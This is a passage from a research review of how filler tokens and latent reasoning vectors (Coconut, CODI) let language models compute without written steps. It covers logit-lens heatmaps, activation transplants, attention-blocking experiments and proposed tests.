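|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 was tested on slightly easier equations because it solved too few of the original ones to give a clear baseline. DeepSeek V3 made only a small net gain on the two-fact questions. With counting as filler, it corrected 135 of its 1,500 answers, so the filler must also have made many right answers wrong.

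Filler hardly helps DeepSeek V3 on other arithmetic. On Greenblatt's nested expressions, accuracy rose only from 16.7 to 18.0 per cent with filler, which could easily be chance. One possible reason for the difference is that the equations come before the question, so the model can't use the question to pick out the relevant variable until it reaches the filler positions. Pfau and colleagues built the same obstacle into one of their tasks, and filler helped there too.

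Brauer and colleagues found that filler helped when it came after the question but not before it, where its columns can't read the problem. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on the one-fact task, but scrambled numbers or letters gave accuracy about 10 points lower. Similarly, in *Preliminary Explorations on Latent Side Task Uplift*, a repeated phrase helped more than vague text that sounded like reasoning. Processing text that it can't predict may use some of the model's capacity, leaving less for the problem.

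A model can also write its own filler. Brauer and colleagues instructed Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, to produce filler and not to reason in words. It followed the format in 71 per cent of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 29 per cent without filler, 39 per cent with 25 dots and 46 per cent with 25 counting tokens. The researchers excluded the 1 per cent of all attempts that contained written reasoning. The model writes the same dot whatever the problem, so the dot passes no result back to the first layer.

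### From the question through the filler to the answer

Attention gives a first indication of how information could move through the filler. In 100 one-fact problems, DeepSeek V3's answer position gave most of its attention to the instructions and solved examples, which left about 20 per cent for everything else. The table shows where the answer position looked at layer 40:

| Condition | Attention to the question | Attention to the filler |
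|---|---|---|
| No filler | 15.8% | None |
| 10 dots | 3–4% | 13% |
| 100 dots | 3–4% | 18% |

The filler positions gave 5 to 12 per cent of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later filler positions also attended to earlier ones. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay that replaces most of the answer's direct connection to the question.

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) shows a similar pattern in a multiple-choice question that Gemma-3-4B answered correctly only with filler. At layer 23 of 34, the filler positions attended strongly to option D, the correct answer. This is one example, chosen because filler helped, so it doesn't establish that the pattern is general.

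A more basic weakness of attention weights as evidence is that they must add up to 100 per cent, so new positions take some attention from old ones even if the new positions hold nothing useful. Transplants can test whether the answer depends on what the filler holds.

Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of problems that added the same number to different facts, and transplanted the filler from one problem in each pair (the donor) into the other. With 100 dots of filler, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the next token. On 409 pairs of equations problems with different middle values, it rose from 236th to 15th. Filler that held the same information for every problem couldn't have favoured the donor's answer.

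The model rarely switched to the donor's answer completely:

| Task | Answers that became the donor's |
|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 13% |
| Equations | 6% |
| Sum of two facts, first fact different | 7% |
| Sum of two facts, second fact different | 3% |

On the one-fact task, the figure rose to 22 per cent when the donor run was right and the other run was wrong. On the equations, the transplant changed 35 per cent of answers, but most of the new answers matched neither problem. A likely reason is that the answer position could still read the original question directly, so it received information about two different problems. The filler is therefore one of several sources of the answer.

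The transplants don't show where the model did the calculation. The columns for the last words of a question have access to the whole problem, so they might compute a value that the filler then copies. Finding 79 at a dot with the lens therefore doesn't prove that the model computed it there. Copying could still raise accuracy by giving the answer position more chances to pick up the value. The filler carries information about the question in either case, but it does part of the calculation only if the value is computed there rather than copied.

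### When the kind of filler matters

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda present a less tidy picture in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They tested 13 models on nested arithmetic and on multiplying two four-digit numbers, with ten solved examples in each prompt. These are some of their results for counting to 100:

| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
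| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The arithmetic result for Opus 4.5 closely matches Greenblatt's. DeepSeek again gained nothing on nested arithmetic, though it did on multiplication.

The largest gain in the survey is probably misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to rise from 62 to 92 per cent on arithmetic when asked to produce counting filler, but it wrote out its reasoning in about 90 per cent of responses. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses, which probably inflated the score because the model is more likely to answer without reasoning when a problem is easy. Results for Opus 4.5 give an idea of the size of this effect. In a setting where it reasoned in 61 per cent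 of responses, it scored 67 per cent on the rest, but it scored 57 or 58 per cent when the researchers prevented almost all written reasoning by starting the answer for it. They couldn't start the answer for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5.

The placement of the filler mattered for Opus 4.5, as it did for the open models. In a test that repeated the word "pause", multiplication accuracy rose from 72 to 81 per cent when the filler came after the question, but only to 73 per cent when it came before. Removing the sentence that explained the filler made no difference.

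Filler also helped Opus 4.5 with a second calculation. The prompt told it to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd, and filler raised the share of odd products for which it did so from 34 to 45 per cent, without making its other multiplications less accurate. This rule can be applied without working out the product, because a product is odd only if both numbers end in an odd digit. Filler produced no significant gain on two harder rules about remainders.

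With Qwen3-235B, the kind of filler mattered much more. The researchers tried 17 kinds, including animals, fruits, prime numbers and random tokens. At one filler length, 13 of them lowered multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no solved examples, but all 17 raised it slightly when the prompt had ten. The kinds that lowered accuracy most without examples tended to raise it most with ten. If filler only gave the model more room to compute, we would expect the kinds to differ less.

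Filler sometimes disrupts the model. Qwen3.5-397B got 91 per cent of multiplications right with ten examples and no filler, but almost none after a list of animals, fruits or colours. After these lists, it produced long outputs instead of short answers. The drop therefore has little to do with how well the model can multiply, and smaller changes in answer length could affect accuracy elsewhere.

### Filler that can't read the question

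The strongest evidence against a purely computational explanation comes from blocking attention. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples and prevented the counting filler from attending to anything before it. The answer position could still attend to both the question and the filler.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 57.3% |
| Filler that could read everything before it | 60.9% |
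| Filler that could read nothing before it | 60.7% |

The filler in the last row had no information about the numbers to be multiplied, yet almost all of the gain remained. The model's average log-probability for the correct answer also rose by about the same amount in both filler conditions. So in this setting, the gain can't have come from the model working on the question at the filler positions.

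The result is a small gain in a model that filler helps only in some settings. With ten examples, counting filler slightly lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on the same task, whether or not the filler positions could attend to the examples. Filler may partly substitute for missing examples, for instance by making the model more likely to give the right kind of answer. Greenblatt's follow-up gives weak evidence that repeating the problem has this effect. On sums of two facts, stating the problem five times raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 65 to 85 per cent without any examples, about as high as it scored with ten examples and the same repetition.

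The same group looked inside Qwen3-235B on a different task, counting the variables in a piece of code. Animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers there. The researchers copied the activations at all the filler positions from a run with animals into a run with Fibonacci numbers, at one layer at a time, and measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

| Layer of the copy, out of 94 | Difference recovered |
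|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 30 | 114% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 70 | −13% |

They conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers, but the recovery at layer 0 doesn't support this. An activation there holds little more than the identity of its token, so copying all of them is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals. That would recover the difference no matter which layers did the useful computation. The decline in recovery at later layers is more informative. Copying at layer 70 is too late to help, which suggests that most of the useful information moves from the filler to the answer position between about layers 30 and 70.

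Linear probes could also predict the correct count from the average activation across the filler. At layer 75, their accuracy was 70 per cent with animals, 55 per cent with Fibonacci numbers and 56 per cent without filler, against 20 per cent by chance. The activations across the more helpful filler therefore contained more information about the answer. Probing doesn't show that the model used this information, but the result makes an explanation based only on attention or position less likely for this task.

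### Weighing the explanations

Filler might help because the model works on the question at those positions. It might also redirect attention, move the answer to a more favourable position, or act as a cue to answer carefully. In those three cases, the filler wouldn't need to hold anything about the question, so some experiments can tell them apart from the first:

| Experiment | Expected if filler holds work on the question | Result |
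|---|---|---|
| Put the filler before the question | The gain disappears | It disappears in DeepSeek V3 and Opus 4.5 |
| Insert filler activations from another problem | The answer moves towards that problem's answer | It does in DeepSeek V3 |
| Stop the filler from reading the question | The gain disappears | It remains in Qwen3-235B without examples |

These results don't contradict one another, because filler can have more than one effect. DeepSeek V3's 30-point gain on the equations is much larger than the 4-point gain that remained in Qwen3-235B after blocking, and only DeepSeek's filler has been shown to carry answers from one problem to another. The best explanation for the large gains is that the model uses filler positions to work on the question, or at least to pass on the results of that work, but this shouldn't be the default explanation for gains of a few points.

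The idea that filler works as a cue to try harder fits the evidence worst. Greenblatt's controls rule out the wording of the prompt as the cause, but the filler itself could still be a cue. A cue would presumably work at full strength as soon as it appears, while extra room for computation should help gradually. The evidence on this is mixed. Opus 4.5 got most of its gain on arithmetic from counting to just 30, but longer filler still helped a little. The transplants are better evidence against a cue, since a cue would be the same for every problem.

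Attention is a more serious rival explanation. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) suggests that blank tokens absorb attention that would otherwise mix the useful tokens together too much. This could explain why filler with no access to the question still helped Qwen3-235B. The paper also suggests that filler at the end gives the last words of the question more routes to affect the answer. This second effect requires filler to carry information about the question, so it is consistent with the transplant results. It is close to the possibility that filler mostly copies values computed elsewhere.

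Extra tokens can also change a model's activations in ways unrelated to the problem. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) studied padding, the blank tokens that software adds to make texts equally long, and found that even a handful could shift a model's internal representations and outputs if the software failed to hide them. Baherwani and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues that attributes gains from meaningless tokens to shifts in activations, and reproduces those gains by changing the activations directly. A gain that can be reproduced this way doesn't require extra positions. One could test the effect of position alone by leaving a gap in the position numbers without adding any tokens.

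Filler doesn't help transformers as widely as it should if attention or position explained most of the benefit. Training doesn't reliably produce the benefit either. When Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, the model came to use some kinds of filler much more than others, but using them brought no lasting gain. In *The Temporal Residual* (2026), a standard model was less accurate with filler than without it, even after training on filler. With the same kind of training, filler raised accuracy by 10 points in a model redesigned to carry a hidden state from each position to the next.

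The most useful experiment still to be run is to block DeepSeek V3's filler positions from attending to the equations and the question. If accuracy falls from 61 per cent to about 31 per cent, the gain depends on information that the filler positions take from the problem. To distinguish calculation from copying, researchers could then let the filler positions attend to the problem only in the early layers, before the intermediate value has formed anywhere. If the gain remains, the filler positions must be able to compute that value themselves.

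## Filler and written steps compared on the same problems

The transplants in DeepSeek V3 show that dots can carry information about a particular problem, but not how the model arranges that information. Brauer and colleagues studied this by giving the model equations problems with no filler, with dots and with written steps, and reading its activations with the logit lens each time. On average, the values under the dots appeared in order through the model's layers, as in an ordinary single pass, rather than from left to right, as in text. In some experiments on other tasks, however, particular values do appear at particular positions.

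### Three pictures of one calculation

The comparison used 500 problems in each condition, with 25 dots in the filler condition. In the written condition, all the solved examples in the prompt had the same format, so that the model would write each value at about the same position every time.

The researchers drew the results as heatmaps, coloured versions of the grid of layers and positions. An ordinary logit-lens heatmap covers a single run. As Lincroft and colleagues explain, each cell usually contains the top-ranked token and one number, such as its probability. A heatmap of 500 runs can't show particular tokens, so each step of the derivation has its own colour. In the earlier example, where the values are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129, the middle variable has the same colour in every problem, whether its value is 79 or 34. The stronger the colour in a cell, the more strongly the lens detects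 that value there, on average. Readers can see whether the colours change from bottom to top, from left to right, or both.

Without filler, the early values appear in shallower layers at the answer position, and the answer appears in deeper ones. With dots, the values appear in the same order from shallower to deeper layers, but they are spread across the filler positions. Other kinds and lengths of filler give the same pattern. With written steps, the values appear in order from left to right across the text, each just before the position where the model writes it.

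Brauer and colleagues conclude that filler looks more like the model's ordinary single pass, spread over the available positions, than like a written derivation. They describe the comparison as a visual average on a single task, "not a quantitative claim that the two are algorithmically distinct".

### How much the pictures show

The colours under the dots change with depth but not from left to right. Only the second fact is informative, because any hidden chain of dependent steps has to run in order of depth.

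Averaging may partly explain that contrast, since it can hide a left-to-right order if the model starts at a different dot in each problem. The written steps lined up across problems because the prompt fixed their format, but nothing specified which dot the model should use for which value. However, averaged heatmaps for sums of two facts do show values at separate positions, so the method can detect such an arrangement when the model uses the same positions each time. Its absence in the equations is therefore moderate evidence against a text-like layout.

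The lens is also biased towards whatever the model is about to output. Just before the model writes "79", the last layers have to represent 79 as the next token, so the value is bound to appear. At a dot, the next token is usually another dot, so 79 can appear only if the model represents it for some other reason. Much of the left-to-right pattern in the written condition therefore comes from the text. However, the values don't stand out much earlier, which is more informative because it suggests that the model works out each one just before writing it.

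The lens doesn't detect all the steps equally well under filler. On problems that DeepSeek V3 solved, the five values were among the top five numbers this often, after adding up scores over the filler positions and the second half of the network:

| Step | Value in the example | Among the top five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 50 | 22% |
| First product | 100 | 42% |
| Middle variable | 79 | 95% |
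| Second product | 158 | 86% |
| Answer | 129 | 65% |

A written derivation would include the first product as clearly as the second. With filler, the model may have finished using the first product before the second half of the network, or it may have taken a shortcut that skips that product. The starting value is in the prompt, and experiments described earlier suggest that models often hold numbers from a prompt in a form that lenses don't detect.

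A heatmap can't show whether the model uses the values it contains. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, give a clear case where it doesn't. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, where $D$ is the digit's place counted from the right, starting at 0:

$$\text{digit} = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The obvious method is to compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down and take the remainder. Linear probes could read both the power and the quotient at the position of $D$, but the answer positions were reading which digit to report from there, not the quotient. The researchers tested this by replacing the keys and values that the answer positions read from the position of $D$ with those from another problem. If the other problem differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the answer never changed, even though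 the quotient was different. If it differed only in $D$, the answer switched to the other problem's answer in 99.8 per cent of cases.

The equations pass part of this test. When the filler came from a problem with a different middle variable, the answer moved towards that problem's answer. But the transplant replaced everything in the filler, including any later values the model had computed from the middle variable. The answer position might have read any of 79, 158 or 129 from the filler, so the result doesn't show that each value feeds into the next.

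### Two facts at different positions

The position of a value clearly matters when the model adds two atomic numbers. With ten dots, these were the places where the lens most often ranked each value first among numbers, on problems that DeepSeek V3 got right:

| Value | Position | Layer | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | The label "Filler:", just before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second fact | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
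| Sum | Answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The Jacobian lens picked out the same three cells. Without filler, the sum was again strong at the answer position, but the two facts were weaker and didn't appear at separate places. With filler, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 arranged the values in much the same way as DeepSeek V3.

Brauer and colleagues used narrower transplants to test whether these positions matter to the answer. They paired problems that share one element, such as "tungsten plus carbon" and "iron plus carbon", so that only one fact differed. They then replaced the filler of one problem with the other's, either everywhere or only where the lens could read that fact. A position counted as readable if the fact was the top number there, at some layer, in more than 15 per cent of correctly solved problems. The figures below are for 50 dots and show how many places the other problem's answer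 rose in the ranking of next tokens, from a starting rank of about 90:

| Filler positions replaced | First fact differs | Second fact differs |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 places | 58 places |
| Only those where the fact is readable | 65 places, from 12 positions | 49 places, from 16 positions |
| All the others | 12 places, from 41 positions | 12 places, from 37 positions |

This gives the 93 per cent mentioned earlier for the first fact and 85 per cent for the second. Some positions may count as readable for both facts, but the 37 positions in the bottom row include all those where only the first fact was readable, and together they carried little information about the second. The two facts are therefore separated across positions, and the answer depends on that separation.

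The left-to-right order of the two facts isn't good evidence of text-like reasoning, because neither fact depends on the other and both are most readable at almost the same depth. The sum depends on both and comes last, but it would also come last in an ordinary forward pass. The model seems to store the two numbers in parallel, in different places, until it needs them. Some of the retrieval may happen at the question's token positions, with the filler positions only copying the results.

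A limit on how much one column can hold might explain the separation. Gurnee and colleagues found only one or two unrelated concepts in a single layer at one position. Two unrelated numbers could interfere with each other there, and filler would give each its own position. That would fit with the weaker traces of both facts without filler, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

The exact position of the second fact doesn't seem to matter much. Most of these experiments used a copy of DeepSeek V3 with its weights rounded to 4 bits. When the researchers repeated the readings on an 8-bit version, the second fact was most readable four positions later than in the 4-bit copy, while the positions for the first fact and the sum didn't change.

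### Facts without a sum

With ten dots, DeepSeek V3 got 756 of 1,000 two-fact problems wrong. The facts were usually still readable in the filler, but the correct sum was not:

| Among the top two numbers | DeepSeek V3, right | DeepSeek V3, wrong | Kimi K2, right | Kimi K2, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 34% | 55% | 72% | 82% |
| The correct sum | 22% | 2% | 11% | 1% |

The facts are probably easier to find in the failures because the sum doesn't displace them from the top two places. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

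The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because they looked only for the correct sum. A model that added 74 and 6 and got 81 would also leave no trace of 80. Looking for the number the model gave would show whether it had added incorrectly or not added at all.

Either kind of failure could come from the limit on depth. The facts are most readable around layer 50, which leaves about ten layers for the addition. The model may finish the first steps too late to do the next one, as with the two-step questions that Biran and colleagues studied. However, the facts could also exist in earlier layers in a form that the lens doesn't detect. A written derivation avoids this problem because the model reads each written number back in at the first layer. If this explanation is right, filler gives the model somewhere to keep the two facts but doesn't let it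 start the addition from the first layer.

Failures on other tasks have a different pattern. When the models had to name a letter of a capital city, the city's name was readable less often in the problems they got wrong. It was among the top two words in 48 per cent of DeepSeek V3's failures and 58 per cent of its successes. For Kimi K2, the figures were 42 and 57 per cent. In some of the failures, the model seems not to have recalled the city at all.

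### Dots trained to replace written steps

Hidden computation might resemble text more closely if a model learns to use dots in place of particular written steps. In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) looked for the missing steps in a four-layer model trained on 3SUM, the task of finding three strings that add up to zero. The model was the same size as the one Pfau and colleagues used. Half of its training examples contained written steps, and the other half had dots instead.

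In the first two layers, the logit lens mostly showed numbers like those in the written steps. Dots first appeared among the top tokens in the third layer and dominated the fourth, where a number from the steps often ranked second. This suggests that the model computed something like the written steps and then overwrote them with dots just before the output.

Bharadwaj then had the system choose the highest-ranked token that wasn't a dot whenever the model ranked a dot first, and feed that token back in. The output now looked like a written solution, and the final answers were as accurate as before. When the system replaced the dots with random tokens, the answers were less accurate.

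This is weaker evidence of a hidden derivation than it seems. After the first replacement, the model was continuing a written solution instead of a row of dots, which it had learned to do in half of its training. The score also counted correct final answers rather than correct steps. A better test would leave the dots in place and check whether the second-ranked token at each dot matches the corresponding step.

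The model may not have needed the dots. Its lists contained seven strings, and Pfau and colleagues found that a model of this size could learn lists of six without filler. It is also unclear whether the steps formed a chain. The paper describes steps that depend on earlier ones, but its sample outputs list pairs of inputs, each followed by a digit. These look more like sums the model could compute in parallel.

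Later work shows more clearly what can happen to written steps when training removes them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, trained a four-layer model to multiply 16 hidden members of a list of 30 numbers, each of which was 1 or −1. A written solution multiplies them in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 15 steps. During training, the researchers blanked out the first eight products, then the next four, then the next two. The final model was always right. Each blank position attended to the two numbers that its product required, and each layer handled one round of products:

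| Layer | Products computed at that layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |

Each missing step kept its own position, as in the written version, but the model computed the 15 sequential steps in four rounds. The researchers imposed much of this arrangement by allowing each layer to update only the positions for its own round. They showed that the layout works and that a model can be trained to learn the computations within it, but they did not show that an ordinary model would develop the same layout.

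*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a similar arrangement that the researchers didn't prescribe. A model was trained on long multiplication while the written steps were gradually removed. Its first layer stored products of single digits at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer read the products needed for each digit of the answer. Counting digits from the right, the products needed for the third digit of the answer include the first digit of one number times the third of the other, the second times the second, and the third times the first. The sequence of written steps had become a set of parallel results at different positions, much like the two atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3. Some newer designs instead reserve positions for the steps in advance. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a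 design that gives each written step its own block of identical blank tokens.

### How closely each case resembles text

The five tests give a different result for each case:

| Case | Content | Order | Placement | Format | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations with dots, DeepSeek V3 | Mostly | By depth | By depth on average, unknown in single problems | Numbers, operations not seen | The answer depends on the dots, links between steps untested |
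| Two facts with dots, DeepSeek V3 | Yes | Only between facts and sum | By position for the facts | Numbers, operations not seen | The answer depends on each fact |
| 3SUM with dots, small trained model | Probably | Unclear | Probably one dot per written token | Closest to text | Untested |
| Products with blanks, small trained model | Yes | By depth | One position per step, largely by design | Values only | Yes |

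The small trained models place their steps most like written text does, but their training started from written steps and kept a position for each one. DeepSeek V3 had no such training. Its use of positions looks least like text on the equations, the only problems here that required it to carry out a long chain of dependent steps.

The two-fact problems can't show whether a model can carry out successive steps over the dots, because the facts don't depend on each other. The equations could show this, but only with measurements on individual problems.

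### A test for single problems

Such a test could use the four values that the model has to compute, which are 100, 79, 158 and 129 in the example. For each problem that the model solves with 25 dots, researchers would apply the lens to every dot at every layer. They would leave out the answer position, where the answer has to form last in any case. Let $w_s(l,p)$ be how strongly the lens detects value $s$ at layer $l$ and position $p$, minus how strongly it detects the same number there in problems where that number plays no part, with negative results set to zero. The average position of the value is then

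$$\bar{p}_s = \frac{\sum_{l,p} w_s(l,p)\, p}{\sum_{l,p} w_s(l,p)}$$

and its average layer comes from the same formula with the last $p$ in the numerator replaced by $l$.

Four values make six pairs. For each problem, the researchers would count the pairs in which the later step is further right, subtract those in which it is further left, and divide by six:

$$\tau_{\text{position}} = \frac{\text{pairs in order} - \text{pairs in reverse}}{6}$$

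A score of 1 means all the steps run from left to right, and 0 means no tendency either way. The same count using layers gives $\tau_{\text{depth}}$. A related measure from Liang and Pan tracks the probability of a correct value from position to position, averaged over layers and problems. Here, each problem gets its own score before any averaging, so it doesn't matter if the model starts at a different dot on each problem.

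With about 300 solved problems, chance would move the average score by only about 0.03, so even a weak left-to-right tendency would be detectable. Measuring the written condition in the same way would show how high the score is for real text.

A second measurement would test whether the chain needs to pass from dot to dot. Researchers could let each dot attend to the question as usual but replace the earlier dots' keys and values with averages over many other problems. This would remove the earlier dots' information about the current problem without greatly disturbing the attention pattern. If each step passes its result to a later dot, the gain from filler should mostly disappear. If every column runs the chain on its own, or only copies values from the question's columns, the gain should remain.

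| Layout | $\tau_{\text{position}}$ | $\tau_{\text{depth}}$ | Accuracy with the link between dots cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Near 1 | Near 0 | Doesn't apply |
| Hidden, along the text | Near 1 | Near 1 | Falls towards 31%, the level without filler |
| Hidden, by depth alone | Near 0 | Near 1 | Stays near 61% |

Based on the published heatmaps, the bottom row is the best guess for DeepSeek V3, but the result could also be mixed. For example, a position score of 0.3 would mean that 65 per cent of pairs were in order, which is a real tendency but much less regular than in text.

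To test whether the second step depends on the first, researchers could use the pairs of problems described earlier, where the starting value differs but the middle variable is 79 in both. As in Darade and Thorat's experiment, they would compare these with pairs where the middle variable differs too. They would transplant only the cells where the middle variable is readable, leaving out deeper layers that might already hold the second product or the answer. If the model computes the answer from the middle variable, the transplant should change the answer only in the pairs where that variable differs.

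None of this requires a new model or unusual resources. Brauer and colleagues ran their experiments on a single workstation with three or four graphics processors, and the activations for a thousand problems in one condition took up about 50 gigabytes.

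## Models trained to reason in hidden vectors

With filler tokens, a result that forms in the last layers can't get back to the first. Latent reasoning models remove this obstacle by passing the vector from the last layer at one position to the first layer at the next, instead of choosing a word. Such a model could carry out its hidden steps one position after another, as in written reasoning, and researchers have found something close to this in small models doing arithmetic. They disagree about how much the models' answers depend on these steps.

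### Sending the last vector back

Most of the evidence comes from two designs, Coconut and CODI. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) followed with *CODI*. In both, a marker after the question switches the model into a mode where each new column starts from the last column's final vector:

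$$x_{i+1}^0 = x_i^L \;\;\text{(Coconut)}, \qquad x_{i+1}^0 = g\big(x_i^L\big) \;\;\text{(CODI)}$$

Here $x_i^L$ includes the rescaling the model applies before its output, and $g$ is a small trained network. An ordinary model would use $\text{embed}(\text{choose}(x_i^L))$ in the same place. After a fixed number of vectors, often six, another marker switches the model back to text, and it answers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) defines the process as a recursion that adds each new vector to the end of the sequence, so later columns can also attend to earlier ones.

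Each hidden vector gives the model another pass through all its layers. GPT-2 small, the model in many of these experiments, has 12 layers, so with six vectors it can compute through 7 × 12 = 84 layers in sequence before the answer. Six written tokens would allow the same depth, but each would pass at most 16 bits back to the first layer. A hidden vector has 768 numbers and could carry several candidate results at once.

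In the earlier equations, the model could now compute 100 by the top of one column and pass it to the bottom of the next, where it would be used to compute 79. The values would then lie in a flat row, which only written steps could produce before. The design allows this layout but doesn't require it. A model can still compute the whole chain up a single column, or work from the question without using the vectors.

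### Learning from written steps

Coconut's training begins with written solutions. Once the model can write them, hidden vectors replace the first step, then the first two, and so on until no text remains before the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, two vectors replace each of the first three steps, and a final stage removes any remaining text. The model learns only from its predictions of the text after the vectors. As Hao and colleagues point out, this rewards a vector for making the rest of the solution easier to predict, not for compressing the step it replaced. But if the rest is "30 + 40 = 70", a vector that contains 30 will help.

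CODI has no stages. One network learns to write out solutions and, at the same time, to answer after six hidden vectors. Training pulls the two tasks together at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", by penalising the difference between its activations in the two cases:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|h^{l}_{\text{written}} - h^{l}_{\text{hidden}}\big|$$

The sum runs over the $M$ layers, and minimising it changes only the hidden side. Shen and colleagues leave the last step out of the written solutions, because the network could otherwise copy the answer from it. Keeping that step lowered GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7 to 31.7 per cent. CODI sets no target for individual vectors, so information can be distributed among them more freely than in Coconut, although the same weights are also trained to write the steps.

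Hao and colleagues compared several ways of training GPT-2 on GSM8K:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% |
| Coconut | 34.1% |
| Coconut's stages, with fixed pause tokens instead of hidden vectors | 24.1% |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% |
| Answering at once | 16.5% |
| Hidden vectors without the stages | 14.4% |

Without written steps to learn from, the hidden vectors didn't help. Similarly, CODI's accuracy fell to 24.5 per cent without the matching penalty. If the vectors do contain a derivation, one obvious reason is that training started from a written one. The pause tokens went through the same training stages but add no serial depth, so feeding vectors back might explain only the 10-point gap between them and Coconut.

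### Recovering the steps

Shen and colleagues applied the logit lens to CODI's vectors on problems that the model solved. The expected intermediate results were among the top five tokens 97.1 per cent of the time when the solution had one such result, 83.9 per cent when it had two and 75.0 per cent when it had three. In their example, vectors with no obvious meaning separate the results. Shen and colleagues suggest that a step may take more than one pass.

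In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) searched for whole solutions in the hidden vectors. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, each with six vectors. In one GSM8K problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the readouts from left to right included 3 and 10, then 30, then 5 and 8, then 40, and then 70.

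This looks much like a written derivation without the arithmetic signs. The two products could come in either order, since neither depends on the other, but each result comes after its inputs. To see how common such cases are, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched backwards from the answer. They counted a solution as found if every number in it was among the top ten tokens at some position before the result it led to. With Coconut on GPT-2, they found solutions for 65 per cent of correct answers, or 93 per cent if inputs could also come from the question. With the other three models, they found solutions for 65 to 71 per cent of correct answers when numbers from the question were allowed, but 8 to 17 per cent when they weren't. Those three models' vectors mostly contain results, and none of the four models often represents the operations.

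The search found solutions for only 24 to 36 per cent of wrong answers. Much of the gap between right and wrong answers comes from how the test works. It first requires the correct answer to be among the top ten tokens at the answer position. This is always true when the model is right, but about half of the wrong answers fail this step before the search reaches any vector. To check for chance matches, the researchers also searched for solutions to other problems, and the best of five unrelated solutions turned up 2 to 8 per cent of the time.

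Dilgren and Wiegreffe also use a method that doesn't need the correct solution. It proposes a calculation that could have produced the number in a vector, changes one of the inputs in the question, and checks whether the number changes to match. For example, if the question is changed so that Carmen solved 4 crosswords, 30 should become 40. In Coconut on GPT-2, this method found a complete solution for 93 per cent of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67 per cent when each had to pass all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower. This is better evidence of a link between readable steps and correct answers, because the method looks for steps leading to whatever the model answered. It shows that the vectors respond to the question as a calculation would, but not that the answer depends on them, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe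 don't claim that it does.

The match also worsens as chains get longer. Liang and Pan, whose multiplication chains were described earlier, found that CODI's vectors held the intermediate values of short chains but left out the middle ones in longer chains. The model computed the last step at the answer position, as an ordinary model might.

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make the more general claim that hidden vectors are compressed but faithful versions of written steps. They trained a linear map to predict the activation at the end of each written step from the matching hidden vectors. The map's predictions had a cosine similarity to the actual activations 0.61 higher than that of the unchanged hidden vectors. This is a weak baseline, because activations at the ends of written steps may be similar whatever the problem, and a map that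 always predicted their average would then also do well. They also learned an "energy" score that fell at every step from question to answer in 99 per cent of chains, but they had trained the score to fall.

### The same patterns without the loop

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether readable steps depend on a model feeding its hidden vectors back. They used GPT-2 models that had gone through Coconut's training stages with fixed tokens in place of those vectors. On arithmetic, the expected intermediate results were readable at the fixed tokens more often than in CODI's vectors, although CODI solved far more problems. Almost none were readable in untrained GPT-2. Readable steps therefore don't require the feedback, which supports the suspicion that the resemblance to written chain of thought comes from training on written steps.

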